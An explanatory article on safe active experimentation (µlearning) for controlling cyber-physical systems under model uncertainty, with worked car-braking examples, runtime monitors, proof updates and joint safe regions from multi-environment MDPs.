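# Safe Active Experimentation to Identify an Unknown System

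## The problem: acting safely without knowing which model is true

Safe active experimentation is a method for controlling a physical system without knowing which of several possible mathematical descriptions of it is right. The learner, a program that improves its behaviour by trial and error, takes only actions that are safe under every remaining description. Some of those actions also serve as experiments whose results contradict one or more of the descriptions. The learner discards those descriptions, which loosens the limits on what it may do. Nathan Fulton and André Platzer worked the method out in full in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), where they call it model update learning, or µlearning. Both were computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University. They intended the method for cyber-physical systems, which are machines such as cars, trains and aircraft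 in which software controls physical motion.

### A car with unknown brakes

A car travels at 10 m/s towards a stopped obstacle 25 m ahead. Once a second, its software either accelerates the car at 2 m/s² or brakes at full strength. The software has no information about the tyres or how wet the road is, so the full braking strength could be 4, 6 or 8 m/s². At speed v and braking strength B, the car takes v/B seconds to stop and averages v/2 while braking, so it needs v²/(2B) metres. From 10 m/s that is 12.5 m with the weakest brakes, about 8.3 m with the middle ones and 6.25 m with the strongest, so the car can still stop in time whichever value is true. It is less obvious whether the car can safely accelerate first.

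Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, has standard terms for this kind of problem, which *Safe AI for CPS* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) also uses. A state is the list of values that matter at one moment, here the car's position and speed. An action is something the software can choose to do. After each action, the environment (the real car on the real road) moves to a new state, and the learner receives a reward, a number that measures how well the step served the goal. The reward might be higher the sooner the car reaches its destination. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and the learner searches for the policy that yields the most reward over the long run.

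The safety constraint is separate from the reward. It is a yes-or-no condition on states, here that the car stays short of the obstacle, and it must hold in every state the car reaches, including those it reaches while still learning. A penalty for collisions would not ensure this, because an ordinary reinforcement learner finds out about a penalty by incurring it. Platzer (2019) observes in *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* that the learner must then still work out which of its many earlier actions contributed to the crash.

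### Controller and plant

A safety proof needs a model, and the models in this line of work have two parts. The controller describes what the software may do. The plant, an old control engineers' word for the thing under control, describes how the world responds, usually in differential equations. For the car, the controller permits braking at any time and permits acceleration if a test on distance and speed succeeds. In the plant, position changes at the rate of the speed, and speed changes at the rate of the chosen acceleration, for at most one second before the software decides again. The whole model is a loop of controller and plant, and the safety claim about it has this shape:

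init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe

The star means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". So the formula means that if the starting state satisfies *init*, every run of controller and plant, however long, ends in a state that satisfies *safe*.

The controller's test depends on the plant. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) illustrates this with a water tank that holds at most m litres and currently holds x. The software chooses a flow f between −1 (draining) and 1 litre per second, and chooses again at least every T seconds. The plant is the equation x′ = f. This controller is unsafe because it may choose full inflow when the tank is full. The water can rise by at most f·T before the next decision, so an inflow is safe if f·T is no more than the remaining room, m − x. With the test f ≤ (m − x)/T added, the controller can be proved safe. Platzer notes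 that, more generally, engineers discover such conditions while attempting the proof, because a sound proof cannot succeed without them.

A controller of this kind determines which actions are permitted, and there are often several. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, called the base learner, chooses among them and tries to find the one that earns the most reward.

### When the proof is about a different car

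According to Platzer's slides *Safe AI for CPS*, a program with a safety proof can still fail if the proof contains a mistake or the model is not accurate enough. Mistakes in the proof are the smaller worry. KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that Fulton and Platzer's papers rely on, has a critical core of fewer than 2,000 lines of code, and researchers have checked its underlying logic in two other theorem provers.

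A wrong model is much harder to guard against. Suppose a designer proves the car safe for B = 8, so the software delays braking until the obstacle is barely more than 6.25 m away. If the brakes can provide only 4 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. The proof is still correct, but it applies to a car with stronger brakes. Mitsch and Platzer write that "all bets are off" if the real system does not fit the model.

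Mitsch and Platzer's remedy is a procedure, also called ModelPlex, that turns a proven model into checks that run while the machine operates. A controller monitor takes the current state and a proposed action, and checks whether the model's proven safety rule permits that action in that state. After the action, a model monitor takes the earlier state, the action and the resulting state, and checks whether the change is consistent with the model. ModelPlex also proves that the checks are correct, so the model's safety guarantee applies to any run that passes them.

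When a model monitor fails in ModelPlex, the machine switches to a fail-safe action (for a car, presumably hard braking). This guarantees safety only if there is a bound on how far the real behaviour can stray from the model. Fulton and Platzer's *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018) presents an algorithm called Justified Speculative Control, which confines a reinforcement learner to the actions that the controller monitor permits for as long as the model monitor passes. Once the model monitor fails, the learner may instead take any action. The reasoning is that a model that has just been wrong about the world is a weak basis for forbidding anything.

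They tried this on a simulated cruise control, where a car must follow another without hitting it or losing it. With an accurate model, the policy that came out of monitored training crashed from none of the 12,848 starting states they tested. Plain Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, produced policies that crashed from more than 10,000 of them. Not crashing is a low bar for a driver, though. After 100,000 training steps the monitored policy still braked too much and lost the leading car from 12,375 starting states, and it kept a steady distance from only 473. (The text of the paper has the monitored learner falling behind less often than Q-learning, but the figures in its own table run the other way.)

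Fulton and Platzer then deliberately made the model inaccurate by shifting the relative position of the cars by two units with a probability of 5 percent. The monitored policy crashed from 3 to 7 starting states, depending on the length of training, which was much better than Q-learning. But this result is only experimental, because the safety theorem for Justified Speculative Control assumes an accurate model and so no longer guarantees safety.

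### The price of assuming the worst

An engineer who does not know how strong a car's brakes are can assume the weakest. Software that always leaves enough road for braking at 4 m/s² is also safe if the brakes can deliver 6 or 8. But a car with the strongest brakes would then always allow twice the stopping distance it needs, at every speed. Fulton and Platzer write that worst-case analyses suffice for safety but are "often overly conservative". Similarly, in slides on a quadrotor that learns to fly from scratch, Akametalu (2017) describes a control law with guaranteed safety as "too restrictive", and suggests learning the disturbance that acts on the craft and recomputing the safe limits from that.

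In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer argue against making the worst case milder by leaving out unlikely disturbances, because a disturbance with a probability of only 5 percent will still occur at some point during a long drive. If the steps are independent, the probability of at least one such disturbance in a hundred steps is more than 99 percent.

Some kinds of uncertainty have no single worst case. For example, an obstacle might stand still, move in a straight line or weave from side to side. Which of these is most dangerous depends on where the robot is, so planning for only one of them does not guarantee safety under the others.

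So µlearning starts from a set of candidate models, each with its own proven rule for staying safe. At first this allows no more freedom than a worst-case design, because an action has to satisfy every candidate's rule. With the three brakes, the rule for B = 4 is the strictest, so it determines which actions are allowed. Once an observation rules out B = 4, µlearning can drop that rule and allow more actions, whereas a worst-case design has to keep it.

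Fulton and Platzer first outlined this scheme in *Safe AI for CPS*, an invited paper for the International Test Conference in the autumn of 2018, as an outer loop around Justified Speculative Control. The full version, with theorems and experiments, followed in 2019 at TACAS, a conference on tools for verifying systems. They used cruise control again, but now an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration and changed from one episode to the next. Over 1,000 training episodes, µlearning had no crashes, while Justified Speculative Control had 204. µlearning also earned more reward. The test favored µlearning because the set of candidates included the true factor, but the result suggests that the extra safety need not reduce performance.

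### Exploring, exploiting and eliminating

Every reinforcement learner has to divide its time between exploitation, which means taking the action that looks best on the evidence so far, and exploration, which means trying something else in case that evidence is misleading. If it only exploits, it can get stuck with a mediocre action because the better one happened to go badly the one time it tried it. But if it only explores, it never uses what it has learned. The standard compromise is epsilon-greedy choice, in which the learner picks an action at random with a small fixed probability, ε, and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimated value. With two actions and ε = 0.1, it takes the worse-looking one on 5 percent of its steps.

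Random exploration is dangerous on a road because the random action might be to accelerate at an obstacle. µlearning removes that danger by letting the base learner explore only among permitted actions. But random exploration is also a slow way to learn about brakes, because it is meant to improve estimates of reward, and an action can do that without helping to distinguish one braking strength from another. Fulton and Platzer therefore also let the learner eliminate models by choosing an action because its result will contradict one of them. A probability they call the elimination rate determines how often the learner must do this, and its role is similar to that of ε.

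### The loop in five steps

The feasible model set contains the candidate models that no observation has yet ruled out. At the start it contains all of them, which for the car are the models with B = 4, B = 6 and B = 8. Each time the learner must make a decision, it goes through the following steps.

1. Filter the actions. Keep only those that the controller monitor of every feasible model permits in the current state. These are the jointly safe actions.
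2. Choose one of them, either for its reward or for its value as an experiment.
3. Act.
4. Observe the new state and the reward. The base learner updates its estimates.
5. Remove every model whose model monitor cannot explain the change from the old state to the new one.

The loop then repeats. As the learner rules out models, the set of actions that pass the filter in a given state can grow but never shrink.

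The method does not depend on which reinforcement learning algorithm makes the choice. In the basic version, Fulton and Platzer leave step 2 entirely to the base learner, which rules out models only as a by-product of ordinary driving. *Safe AI for CPS* outlined an extension in which the learner would always pick an experiment. The elimination rate, introduced in the 2019 paper, allows behavior between these two extremes.

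All of this keeps the car safe only if the initial set includes the accurate model, the one that correctly describes the real system. The monitors cannot establish that beforehand. Platzer concedes that no analysis will help if every candidate is completely wrong. If the designers are only unsure which candidate is right, the loop can work out which, so safety depends heavily on how they choose the candidates.

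## Drawing up the set of candidate models

For each candidate model, the designers must supply equations for the plant, a controller, and a machine-checked proof that the controller keeps that plant safe. ModelPlex then derives the candidate's two monitors from the proven formula. Fulton and Platzer call the whole package a monitored model.

### Reading a candidate aloud

KeYmaera X works in differential dynamic logic, a notation that combines program steps with differential equations. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give a short example about a train that must stop before a point e on the track. It describes the car equally well if e is the position of the obstacle. Here x is the position, v the speed and a the current acceleration. A and B are the strengths of full acceleration and full braking, T is the longest time between two decisions,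 and t is a clock. The parts are:

- init: A > 0 ∧ B > 0 ∧ T > 0 ∧ x + v²/(2B) ≤ e
- ctrl: (a := −B) ∪ (?(x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e); a := A)
- plant: t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}
- safe: x ≤ e

The symbol ∧ stands for "and", so the first line means that A, B and T are positive and the car's position plus its stopping distance is at most e.

In the second line, := sets a variable, ∪ marks a choice, the semicolon means "and then", and the question mark marks a test that must succeed before the run can continue. So the controller may either set a to −B, or carry out the test and then set a to A. The first three terms of the test give the car's position after T seconds of acceleration, and the last term is the distance it would then need to stop. Suppose B = 6 and the car is 25 m from the obstacle, moving at 10 m/s. It would cover 11 m in the next second, then need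 12 m to stop from its new speed of 12 m/s. The total of 23 m is less than 25 m, so this candidate permits acceleration.

The plant line sets the clock to zero, then lets position change at the rate v, speed at the rate a and the clock at the rate 1. The conditions after the & sign limit how long this may continue. The clock must not pass T, and the speed must not drop below zero, since brakes do not push a car backwards. The four parts combine into the formula init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe, which means that a car that starts with enough room to stop will never pass e.

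The proof depends on finding a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start, implies safety, and remains true after every round. Here *init* is such a condition. While the car brakes, x rises at the rate v and the stopping distance v²/(2B) falls at the same rate, so their sum is constant. While the car accelerates, the sum rises, but the controller has already checked that it will still be within e at the next decision.

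Fulton and Platzer require every candidate to have this form, with no loop inside the controller. Their safety theorem covers models with a clock that restarts at each decision.

The monitors are much shorter than the proofs. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) derives one for a car whose controller sets the velocity directly. The monitor is p⁺ = p ∧ p + Tv⁺ > 0 ∧ t⁺ = 0, where a plus sign marks a value after the controller has run. It requires the controller to leave the position unchanged, choose a velocity that keeps the position above zero for the next T seconds, and reset the clock. The check uses only the values before and after the controller runs, so the controller can be a neural network that nobody can interpret.

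A model monitor compares the observed state with the solution of the plant's equations. After t seconds of braking from speed v with deceleration B, the car should be moving at v − Bt and should have travelled vt − Bt²/2. For B = 6 m/s², a car braking from 10 m/s should be moving at 4 m/s after one second and should have travelled 7 m.

### Changing a model and its proof together

No algorithm can decide every safety claim of this kind, so people have to guide the prover, and doing that again for every guess about the brakes would be slow. Fulton and Platzer address this with the verification-preserving model update, which takes a formula and its proof and returns a new formula with a new proof.

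This is possible partly because KeYmaera X stores a proof as a small program, called a tactic, which software can edit and run again. The plant is the model's assumption about the world, and the controller follows from the plant and the safety condition. Software can therefore change the plant and derive the matching controller and proof. Designers would normally do this in advance, because recomputing proofs is too slow for most moving machines.

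The simplest update replaces a symbol with a number. The tactic for the braking car assumes the initial condition, applies the loop rule with the invariant that the distance to the obstacle exceeds v²/(2B), and runs the automatic prover on whatever remains. Substituting 4, 6 and 8 for B in both the formula and the tactic gives the three candidates for the car. An automated version identifies which symbols are parameters and uses the initial conditions to limit their values.

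Another update replaces worst-case bounds with approximations from a series expansion. Suppose a force fades as e^(−y), where y grows with time. The crudest upper bound is 1, its value at the start. The sum of the first three terms of the series, 1 − y + y²/2, also never falls below the true value, and at y = 0.5 it is 0.625, where the true value is about 0.607. The update adds a step to the proof to show that the approximation is a bound, so the controller has more freedom to act without losing the guarantee.

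A third update adds a disturbance d, so that the car's speed changes at the rate a + d, where d can take any value between two limits. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer require the controller to allow for the worst d, which reduces braking and increases acceleration. The stopping distance becomes v²/(2(B − dmax)), where dmax is the upper limit of d. With B = 6 and dmax = 1 m/s², the car needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s instead of 8.3 m.

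An update makes a static obstacle move by giving the point (x, y) its own differential equations, such as those for circular motion. (Fulton and Platzer print x′ = −y and y′ = −x, which describes a hyperbola, so one of the signs must be a mistake.) The new controller avoids the entire circle instead of a single point, even while the obstacle is on the far side. The update also adds a few lemmas about circular motion where the proof needs them.

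The last and most ambitious update, Learn Linear Dynamics, starts with no model, only data from earlier runs and a safety condition. It searches exhaustively for equations that fit the data, uses their solutions to compute a safe controller, and proves the result. It works only for linear equations whose solutions can be written in a kind of arithmetic where a computer can decide whether any statement is true.

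The proof gives no reason to believe the learned equations hold at speeds or on surfaces missing from the data. The same applies to the other four, because an update preserves the link between a model and its safety rule but does not affect whether the model is true.

Designers can also chain updates. For the cruise-control test, Fulton and Platzer used one update to insert the unknown factor into the equations and another to give it concrete values. *Safe AI for CPS* suggests applying every available update to every model, and then to the results, for a fixed number of rounds. The designers would then only have to start from a model that some chain of updates turns into the accurate one, instead of writing down the accurate model themselves. But the set grows fast, since five updates over three rounds could turn one model into as many as 156.

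### What the safety theorem needs from the set

The theorem assumes that the initial set includes the accurate model. This means that whenever that model's controller permits an action, the state that actually follows must be one its plant allows. A candidate with a disturbance term can be accurate even if no one knows what causes the disturbance.

In the arXiv version of the paper, Fulton and Platzer prove the theorem by induction, relying only on the accurate model. Its model monitor never fails, so the learner never removes it from the set. Every action has therefore passed its controller monitor, which means its safety proof applies to the real car. The other candidates contribute nothing to safety and can only rule out actions until the learner removes them.

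Adding candidates as a precaution restricts what the car may do. Suppose the designers worry about worn brakes and add a candidate with B = 3. At 10 m/s the car must now always leave 16.7 m to stop instead of 12.5 m, at least until an observation rules out that candidate. If they also add B = 1 for an icy road, the stopping distance becomes 50 m, but the car in the example starts only 25 m from the obstacle. No action is then safe under every candidate, and the method cannot start, because it requires at least one such action in every state. For that starting point, every candidate in the set must have a B of at least 2.

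The accurate model must also stay accurate. A car that has ruled out B = 4 and B = 6 on a dry road keeps only the rule for B = 8, which does not protect it when the road turns wet. Fulton and Platzer address one form of this problem in a simulation where a car crosses an intersection and then meets a pedestrian, who may stay on the sidewalk or step into the crosswalk. After the car finishes the intersection, the learner restores the full set of models. This is safe if every state in which the first task can end is also a safe starting state for the second. But the designers have to know where one task ends and the next begins, and there is no such defined point for restoring the set when a car reaches a wet patch.

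### Exact values or ranges

A more basic difficulty is that a quantity such as braking strength, B, can be any real number, while the three candidates form a grid of exact values. A finer grid would include 5 and perhaps 5.5, but it would still miss 5.3. Adding points makes it more likely that some candidate is close to the true value, but the theorem requires one that is exactly right. Even if B is exactly 6, measurement noise could make the speed after a braking test read 4.1 m/s, which would contradict the correct candidate.

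A candidate can instead allow a range of values for B. For example, three candidates could allow 3 to 5, 5 to 7, and 7 to 9. Together they cover every value from 3 to 9, which no finite grid can do. The disturbance update can produce models much like these. Each candidate's controller must be designed for the weakest braking in its range, and its model monitor must accept every result that the range allows. The first candidate's monitor, for instance, must accept any speed from 5 to 7 m/s after one second of braking from 10 m/s.

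Ranges restrict the car more than an exact grid does. If B is 4, the grid lets the car eventually plan on a stopping distance of 12.5 m from 10 m/s, while the range from 3 to 5 means it must always allow 16.7 m. Narrower ranges reduce this restriction but require more candidates. For a physical quantity that varies continuously, the restriction is usually worth accepting, because the exact grid's guarantee assumes that the true value is one of the grid points, which is almost certainly false. The grid makes more sense where the alternatives are separate, as with a pedestrian who either crosses or does not.

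Fulton and Platzer mention two ways to make the safety check computable when a model has unknown parameters: restrict each parameter to a list of values, or add a procedure that identifies its value. Feng and colleagues, who include Platzer, take the second approach, using a single model whose bounds on the unknown parameters tighten as the machine runs. They class Fulton and Platzer's 2019 method among those limited to "finite model families".

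### When no candidate survives

Suppose the designers have kept the grid of 4, 6 and 8, and the true B is 5. The car brakes for one second from 10 m/s and slows to 5 m/s. The candidates predicted 6, 4 and 2 m/s, so all the model monitors fail and the learner removes every candidate.

The listing that Fulton and Platzer published then computes the available actions with this line:

`avail = {a ∈ A : ∀ m ∈ M, m.safe(s_curr, a)}`

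The filter keeps each action a that is safe for all models m in M. But M is now empty, and any claim about all members of an empty set is true because no member can make it false. (The prototype is written in Python, whose `all` function likewise returns True for an empty list.) So every action passes the filter, and the learner loses every restriction on what it may do just when it has found that it understands the brakes less well than anyone assumed.

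The car is now 17.5 m from the obstacle. If the base learner accelerates for a second, the car reaches 7 m/s with 11.5 m left. If it accelerates for another second, the car reaches 9 m/s with 3.5 m left and needs 8.1 m to stop. Even with full braking, it would hit the obstacle at nearly 7 m/s. All three rules that the learner threw away would have forbidden the second acceleration.

This crash is a deduction from the listing, and Fulton and Platzer do not report one. It does not contradict their theorem, since the accurate model was never in the set. *Safe AI for CPS* suggests that if the set becomes empty, the learner could turn to an unverified model as a last resort. But neither that paper's listing nor the later one contains a test for an empty set.

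The remedy is to add that test, treat an empty set as an alarm, and hand control to a fallback, which for the car would be hard braking until it stops. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes a precedent, VeriPhy, which turns verified models into machine code that corrects unsafe commands from an unverified controller and flags departures from the modelled physics. Shielding, the approach that Feng and colleagues build on, avoids the problem because a shield overrides any action that it cannot prove safe. If there were no model left to prove anything with, it would block everything except the fallback. The µlearning listing instead permits any action that no remaining model rules out, which gives the same results as shielding until the set is empty, when it permits every action.

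An alarm of this kind misses some failures. If the brakes deliver 6 m/s² in town but only 4 m/s² at motorway speeds, a few gentle tests will remove B = 4 and B = 8 and leave B = 6. The set is not empty, so the alarm does not go off before the car brakes hard at high speed.

The fallback may also come too late. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) separates bad control decisions, which a monitor can cancel before they reach the motors, from departures in the physics, which show up only in their effects. An empty set always indicates a departure in the physics. This does no harm with B = 5, because the car had been leaving enough room for brakes of 4 m/s² and needs only 2.5 m to stop when the alarm comes. It might do harm with B = 3, because a car following the rule for B = 4 could begin to brake 12.5 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, and it would hit the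 obstacle at 5 m/s however promptly the alarm sounded. An alarm can make up for a gap in the middle of the set, but the weakest candidate has to be at least as weak as the real brakes.

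## Allowing only actions that are safe under every remaining model

With the candidates in place, the learner filters its actions at every decision and keeps only the jointly safe ones.

### The jointly safe set

For a state s and a feasible model set M, the jointly safe set is

J(s, M) = {a : the controller monitor of every m in M permits a in s}

This is the intersection of the sets that the models permit separately. It usually shrinks as the car approaches the obstacle.

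The car from the opening example is 25 m from the obstacle and moving at 10 m/s, and it can now coast at constant speed as well as accelerate or brake. By the same calculation as for B = 6, for any B the car needs 11 + 144/(2B) metres to stop if it accelerates first, 10 + 100/(2B) if it coasts first, and 100/(2B) if it brakes at once.

| Action | B = 4 | B = 6 | B = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate for 1 s, then brake | 29 m | 23 m | 20 m |
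| Coast for 1 s, then brake | 22.5 m | 18.3 m | 16.3 m |
| Brake now | 12.5 m | 8.3 m | 6.3 m |

With 25 m available, accelerating is safe under the models with B = 6 and B = 8 but not under the model with B = 4. Coasting and braking are safe under all three, so the car may do either. If B = 4 were not in the set, the car could also accelerate.

The intersection makes sense only if "brake" is the same action in every model. In the train controller described earlier, braking sets a to −B. Once the designers substitute numbers for B, the three candidates contain a := −4, a := −6 and a := −8. Read literally, these are three different actions, each permitted by only one candidate, so the intersection contains no braking action. Designers can avoid this by treating the action as a command and modeling its effect in the plant. Feng and colleagues do this in a version of their train example, where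 the driver commands an acceleration u and the train accelerates at θu + φ, with θ and φ unknown. Similarly, the unknown factor in Fulton and Platzer's cruise-control test is part of the plant. For the car, the shared action is "apply the brakes fully", and the models differ only in how much that slows it down.

### The algorithm line by line

Reworded slightly, the basic µlearning algorithm is:

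```
1   previous = current = start
2   action = none
3   while the task is unfinished:
4       if action is not none:
5           M = models in M that can explain (previous, action, current)
6       allowed = actions that every model in M permits in current
7       action = choose(allowed)
8       previous = current
9       current, reward = environment(current, action)
10      update(previous, action, current, reward)
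```

The functions `choose` and `update` belong to the base learner. Suppose the true braking strength is 6 m/s².

On the first pass, line 4 skips the elimination because there is no change of state to explain yet. Line 6 computes the jointly safe set, and line 7 lets the base learner choose from it. Acceleration is not in the set, so the base learner cannot choose it, however high its estimated reward. Suppose the base learner chooses to coast. Line 8 stores the old state, and line 9 runs the real car for one second and returns a reward and the new state, which is 15 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s. Line 10 updates the base learner's estimates.

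On the second pass, line 5 runs the three model monitors. All three models make the same prediction for coasting, so they all stay in the set. Coasting again would need at least 16.3 m, even with the strongest brakes, so only braking passes line 6. The car slows to 4 m/s and ends up 8 m from the obstacle.

Only the model with B = 6 predicted that speed, so on the third pass line 5 removes B = 4 and B = 8. Line 6 then applies only the rule for B = 6. Accelerating would move the car 5 m, and it would then need 3 m to stop from 6 m/s. The total is 8 m, exactly the distance available, so the rule permits accelerating. The rule for B = 4 would have required 9.5 m.

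This is why line 5 comes before line 6. In the opposite order, the rule for B = 4 would restrict the car for another second after the evidence had refuted that model. Here that would only delay the car slightly, but in other cases it could leave the learner with no permitted action. A model's proof covers only states that its plant can reach, and after a contradiction the car may be in a state the proof doesn't cover. The monitor that Fulton and Platzer derive in *Safe AI for CPS* permits even braking only if the car can stop within the remaining road, so a refuted model with a monitor like that might forbid every action.

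Line 6 must also test each action in the state where the car will take it. A car that is 30 m away at 10 m/s may accelerate, since this needs at most 29 m. But if the car coasts for a second first, it has only 20 m left, and the earlier result no longer applies. The formal definition in the 2019 paper has an indexing error and, as printed, tests each action in the previous state, but the published listing is correct.

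### Why the car stays safe

In full, the induction that proves the safety theorem shows that two facts hold before the first decision and that every step preserves them:

- The car is in a safe state, which it reached by a run that the accurate model allows.
- The accurate model is still in the feasible set.

At the start, the car's state satisfies the accurate model's initial condition, and that model is in the set by assumption. Suppose both facts hold before some later decision.

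1. The accurate model is in the set, so the learner's chosen action has passed its controller monitor. The model's own controller could have taken that action.
2. The model is accurate, so its plant allows the state that follows.
3. The car has therefore completed one more round of the model's controller and plant. The model's safety proof covers any number of rounds, so the new state is safe.
4. The model can explain the change of state, so it passes its model monitor, and line 5 keeps it in the set.

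Both facts then hold before the next decision, and the same reasoning repeats for the whole run. Fulton and Platzer also state the second fact as a separate theorem, for models with a finite number of actions. The argument does not depend on how well the base learner has learned or on the probability of any event, so it applies from the start of training.

The first fact has to cover the run as well as the state. Fulton and Platzer's printed proof carries forward only the claim that the current state is safe, which is too weak. A car 1 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s has not hit anything, so its state counts as safe, but no action can prevent a crash. The loop invariant excludes this state because it requires that the car can stop before reaching the obstacle. The invariant holds throughout any run that starts in a state satisfying the model's initial condition. Since nobody knows which model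 is accurate, the designers should make sure that the starting state satisfies the initial condition of every candidate.

Step 4 needs a model monitor that never raises a false alarm. ModelPlex guarantees the converse, that a change which passes the monitor fits the model. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer note that some ways of deriving a monitor make it conservative, so it may reject behaviour that fits the model. With a single model and a fail-safe action, a false alarm might cause an unnecessary stop, but in µlearning it could remove the accurate model, and the theorem would then no longer guarantee the car's safety.

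### Why the learner obeys the other models

None of these steps uses the controller monitor of any other model. If the real B is 8, the car could safely accelerate from 25 m, and obeying the rule for B = 4 only slows it down. But if the real B is 4, that rule prevents a crash. Accelerating for a second would leave the car 14 m from the obstacle at 12 m/s, when it needs 18 m to stop. Even if it then braked fully, it would hit the obstacle at nearly 6 m/s. The learner has to obey all three rules because it has no evidence yet about which case it is in.

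Requiring only a majority of the models to agree would be unsafe. Accelerating from 25 m is safe under two of the three models, so a majority vote would allow it. If the three braking strengths were equally likely, the car would crash in one case out of three. Relying on the most probable model is also unsafe, because a less probable model may be the accurate one.

In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer acknowledge that requiring actions to be safe under every remaining model is "often restrictive". A model's rule can even forbid the test that would refute that model. The method takes little computation, since three models and three actions require nine checks per decision, each a short piece of arithmetic. For the brakes, the learner would only need to check the smallest remaining B, but when there is no single worst case, it must check every model.

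### When no action suits every model

The learner also needs at least one action that passes all the checks. Fulton and Platzer call this action availability and make it part of the definition of a µlearning process. In every state, some action must be acceptable to all the models that can explain the latest change. The safety theorem covers only processes that meet this condition, and nothing in the algorithm checks it. If the jointly safe set is empty, line 7 has nothing to choose from and the algorithm specifies no action, but the car keeps moving. (An empty feasible set has the opposite effect, since every action then passes.)

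Proving that each model always permits some action does not solve the problem, because the models may permit different ones.

Suppose a deer is standing in the road 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s. The brakes are known to provide 4 m/s², so the car needs 12.5 m to stop, while swerving around the deer takes only 8 m. In one model, the deer will run to the right when the car gets close, so swerving left is safe. In the other, it will run to the left, so swerving right is safe.

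If the car coasts for another second, it will be 10 m from the deer, too close to brake but far enough to swerve, so coasting is safe under both models. If the deer has not moved by then, both models are still feasible, but only a swerve to the left is safe under one and only a swerve to the right is safe under the other, so the jointly safe set is empty. Every action so far has passed every monitor. The mistake was to coast at 20 m, when the car could still have braked safely under both models.

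### Keeping an action available

The simplest protection against an empty jointly safe set is a fallback action that is safe under each candidate model whenever that model's invariant holds. For the car with unknown brakes, the fallback is full braking. This protection is guaranteed to work if the starting state satisfies the invariants of all the candidates.

To see why, suppose the invariants of all the feasible models hold and the learner takes a jointly safe action. Line 5 then removes every model that cannot explain the new state, and each remaining model's proof guarantees that its invariant still holds there. So every remaining model's invariant holds before the next decision, and all of these models permit the fallback. This argument also depends on removing models before filtering actions, because a refuted model's invariant may not hold.

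Feng and colleagues require a similar proof for their single adaptable model. They write the formula as Inv → ⟨Ctrl⟩ true, with the model's assumptions and current bounds added to the left-hand side. It means that whenever the invariant and these added conditions hold, the controller has at least one way to pass its own tests. They extract a fallback policy from the controller, and in the train examples this policy can be full braking. For µlearning, the designers would have to supply such a proof for every candidate, with the same fallback command in each.

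In the deer example, the designers could change both controllers so that they always avoid the deer by braking. Coasting first and then braking would take 22.5 m, so coasting from 20 m away would be unsafe under both models. The car would brake immediately and stop 7.5 m short of the deer. The drawback is that the car could never rely on swerving, even where a swerve would be safe. Some machines, such as aeroplanes in flight, also cannot stop and have no equally dependable action.

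Another option is look-ahead, or checking the consequences of an action before taking it. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) describes a safety controller that does this for a single system. Its monitor searches for future paths from a proposed input that would violate the safety specification. If it finds one, the controller switches to a backup sequence of inputs that keeps the system safe for all time.

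In µlearning, the look-ahead would have to use every feasible model. For each proposed action, the learner would predict the next state under each model, work out which models would be consistent with observing that state, and check that at least one action is permitted under all of them. Coasting towards the deer would fail this check, because under both models the deer could stand still for another second. If both models instead predicted that the deer would start to run within that second, coasting would pass, because the direction it ran would rule out one model and the remaining model would permit the correct swerve.

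A one-step look-ahead can miss a dead end two steps away. As Feng and colleagues point out, most methods that analyse safety while the machine runs guarantee it only for a limited time. A backup manoeuvre that can keep the machine safe indefinitely removes this limit, since the look-ahead only has to confirm that the manoeuvre will still be available after the next action. The designers then still need a common fallback that is safe under every feasible model, although it can be a sequence of actions instead of a single one.

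### Computing a joint safe region

Designers can also do the whole look-ahead in advance by computing all the states from which the learner can stay safe without knowing which model is accurate. Researchers have studied this problem for Markov decision processes, which give the probability of each next state for every state and action. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2014) looks for a single strategy that works in two possible environments. The environments serve as candidate models, since they share their states and actions but differ in what the actions do.

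A state can be safe in each environment separately but unsafe when the driver doesn't know which environment is the real one. The state 10 m from the deer is an example, because a driver could avoid the deer only by knowing which way it would run. Raskin and Sankur's algorithm for reaching a target first finds the states that are safe in both environments. It then pools the transitions, so that an action can lead anywhere that either environment allows, and keeps only the states from which some strategy can stay inside that first set.

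In the deer example, the pooled calculation discards the state at 10 m because every action there leads to a collision in at least one environment. Coasting from 20 m can lead to that state, so coasting there is no longer allowed. The state at 20 m remains in the safe region because the car can still brake there.

Pooling alone is too cautious, because it lets the deer follow one model now and the other a second later. Raskin and Sankur avoid this by treating any transition that is possible in only one environment as proof that the system is in that environment, and they consider only that environment from then on.

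With more than two environments, an observation may rule out some and leave several. van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges (2023), in *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs*, therefore pair each state with the set of environments still possible. One of their examples has three environments and three final guesses, each right in only one environment. Before guessing, the learner can ask two questions. The answer to the first separates environment 1 from the others, and the answer to the second separates environment 2 from environment 3. Their goal is to reach a target with probability one rather than to stay safe, but the same pairing works for both. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2024) proves that, for a broad class of long-run goals, if any winning strategy exists, there is one that depends only on the current state and the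 environments still possible.

Applied to µlearning, this gives a safe region W(M) for each feasible model set M. It is the largest collection of states that satisfies the following rule:

- A state s is in W(M) if it is safe and there is an action a for which every next state s′ that some model in M allows is in W(M′). Here M′ is the set of models in M that can explain the change from s to s′.

A learner that starts inside W(M) and follows this rule always has another allowed action, provided that the accurate model is in M. The rule also accounts for what the learner will find out later, so it can allow actions that requiring a common fallback would forbid.

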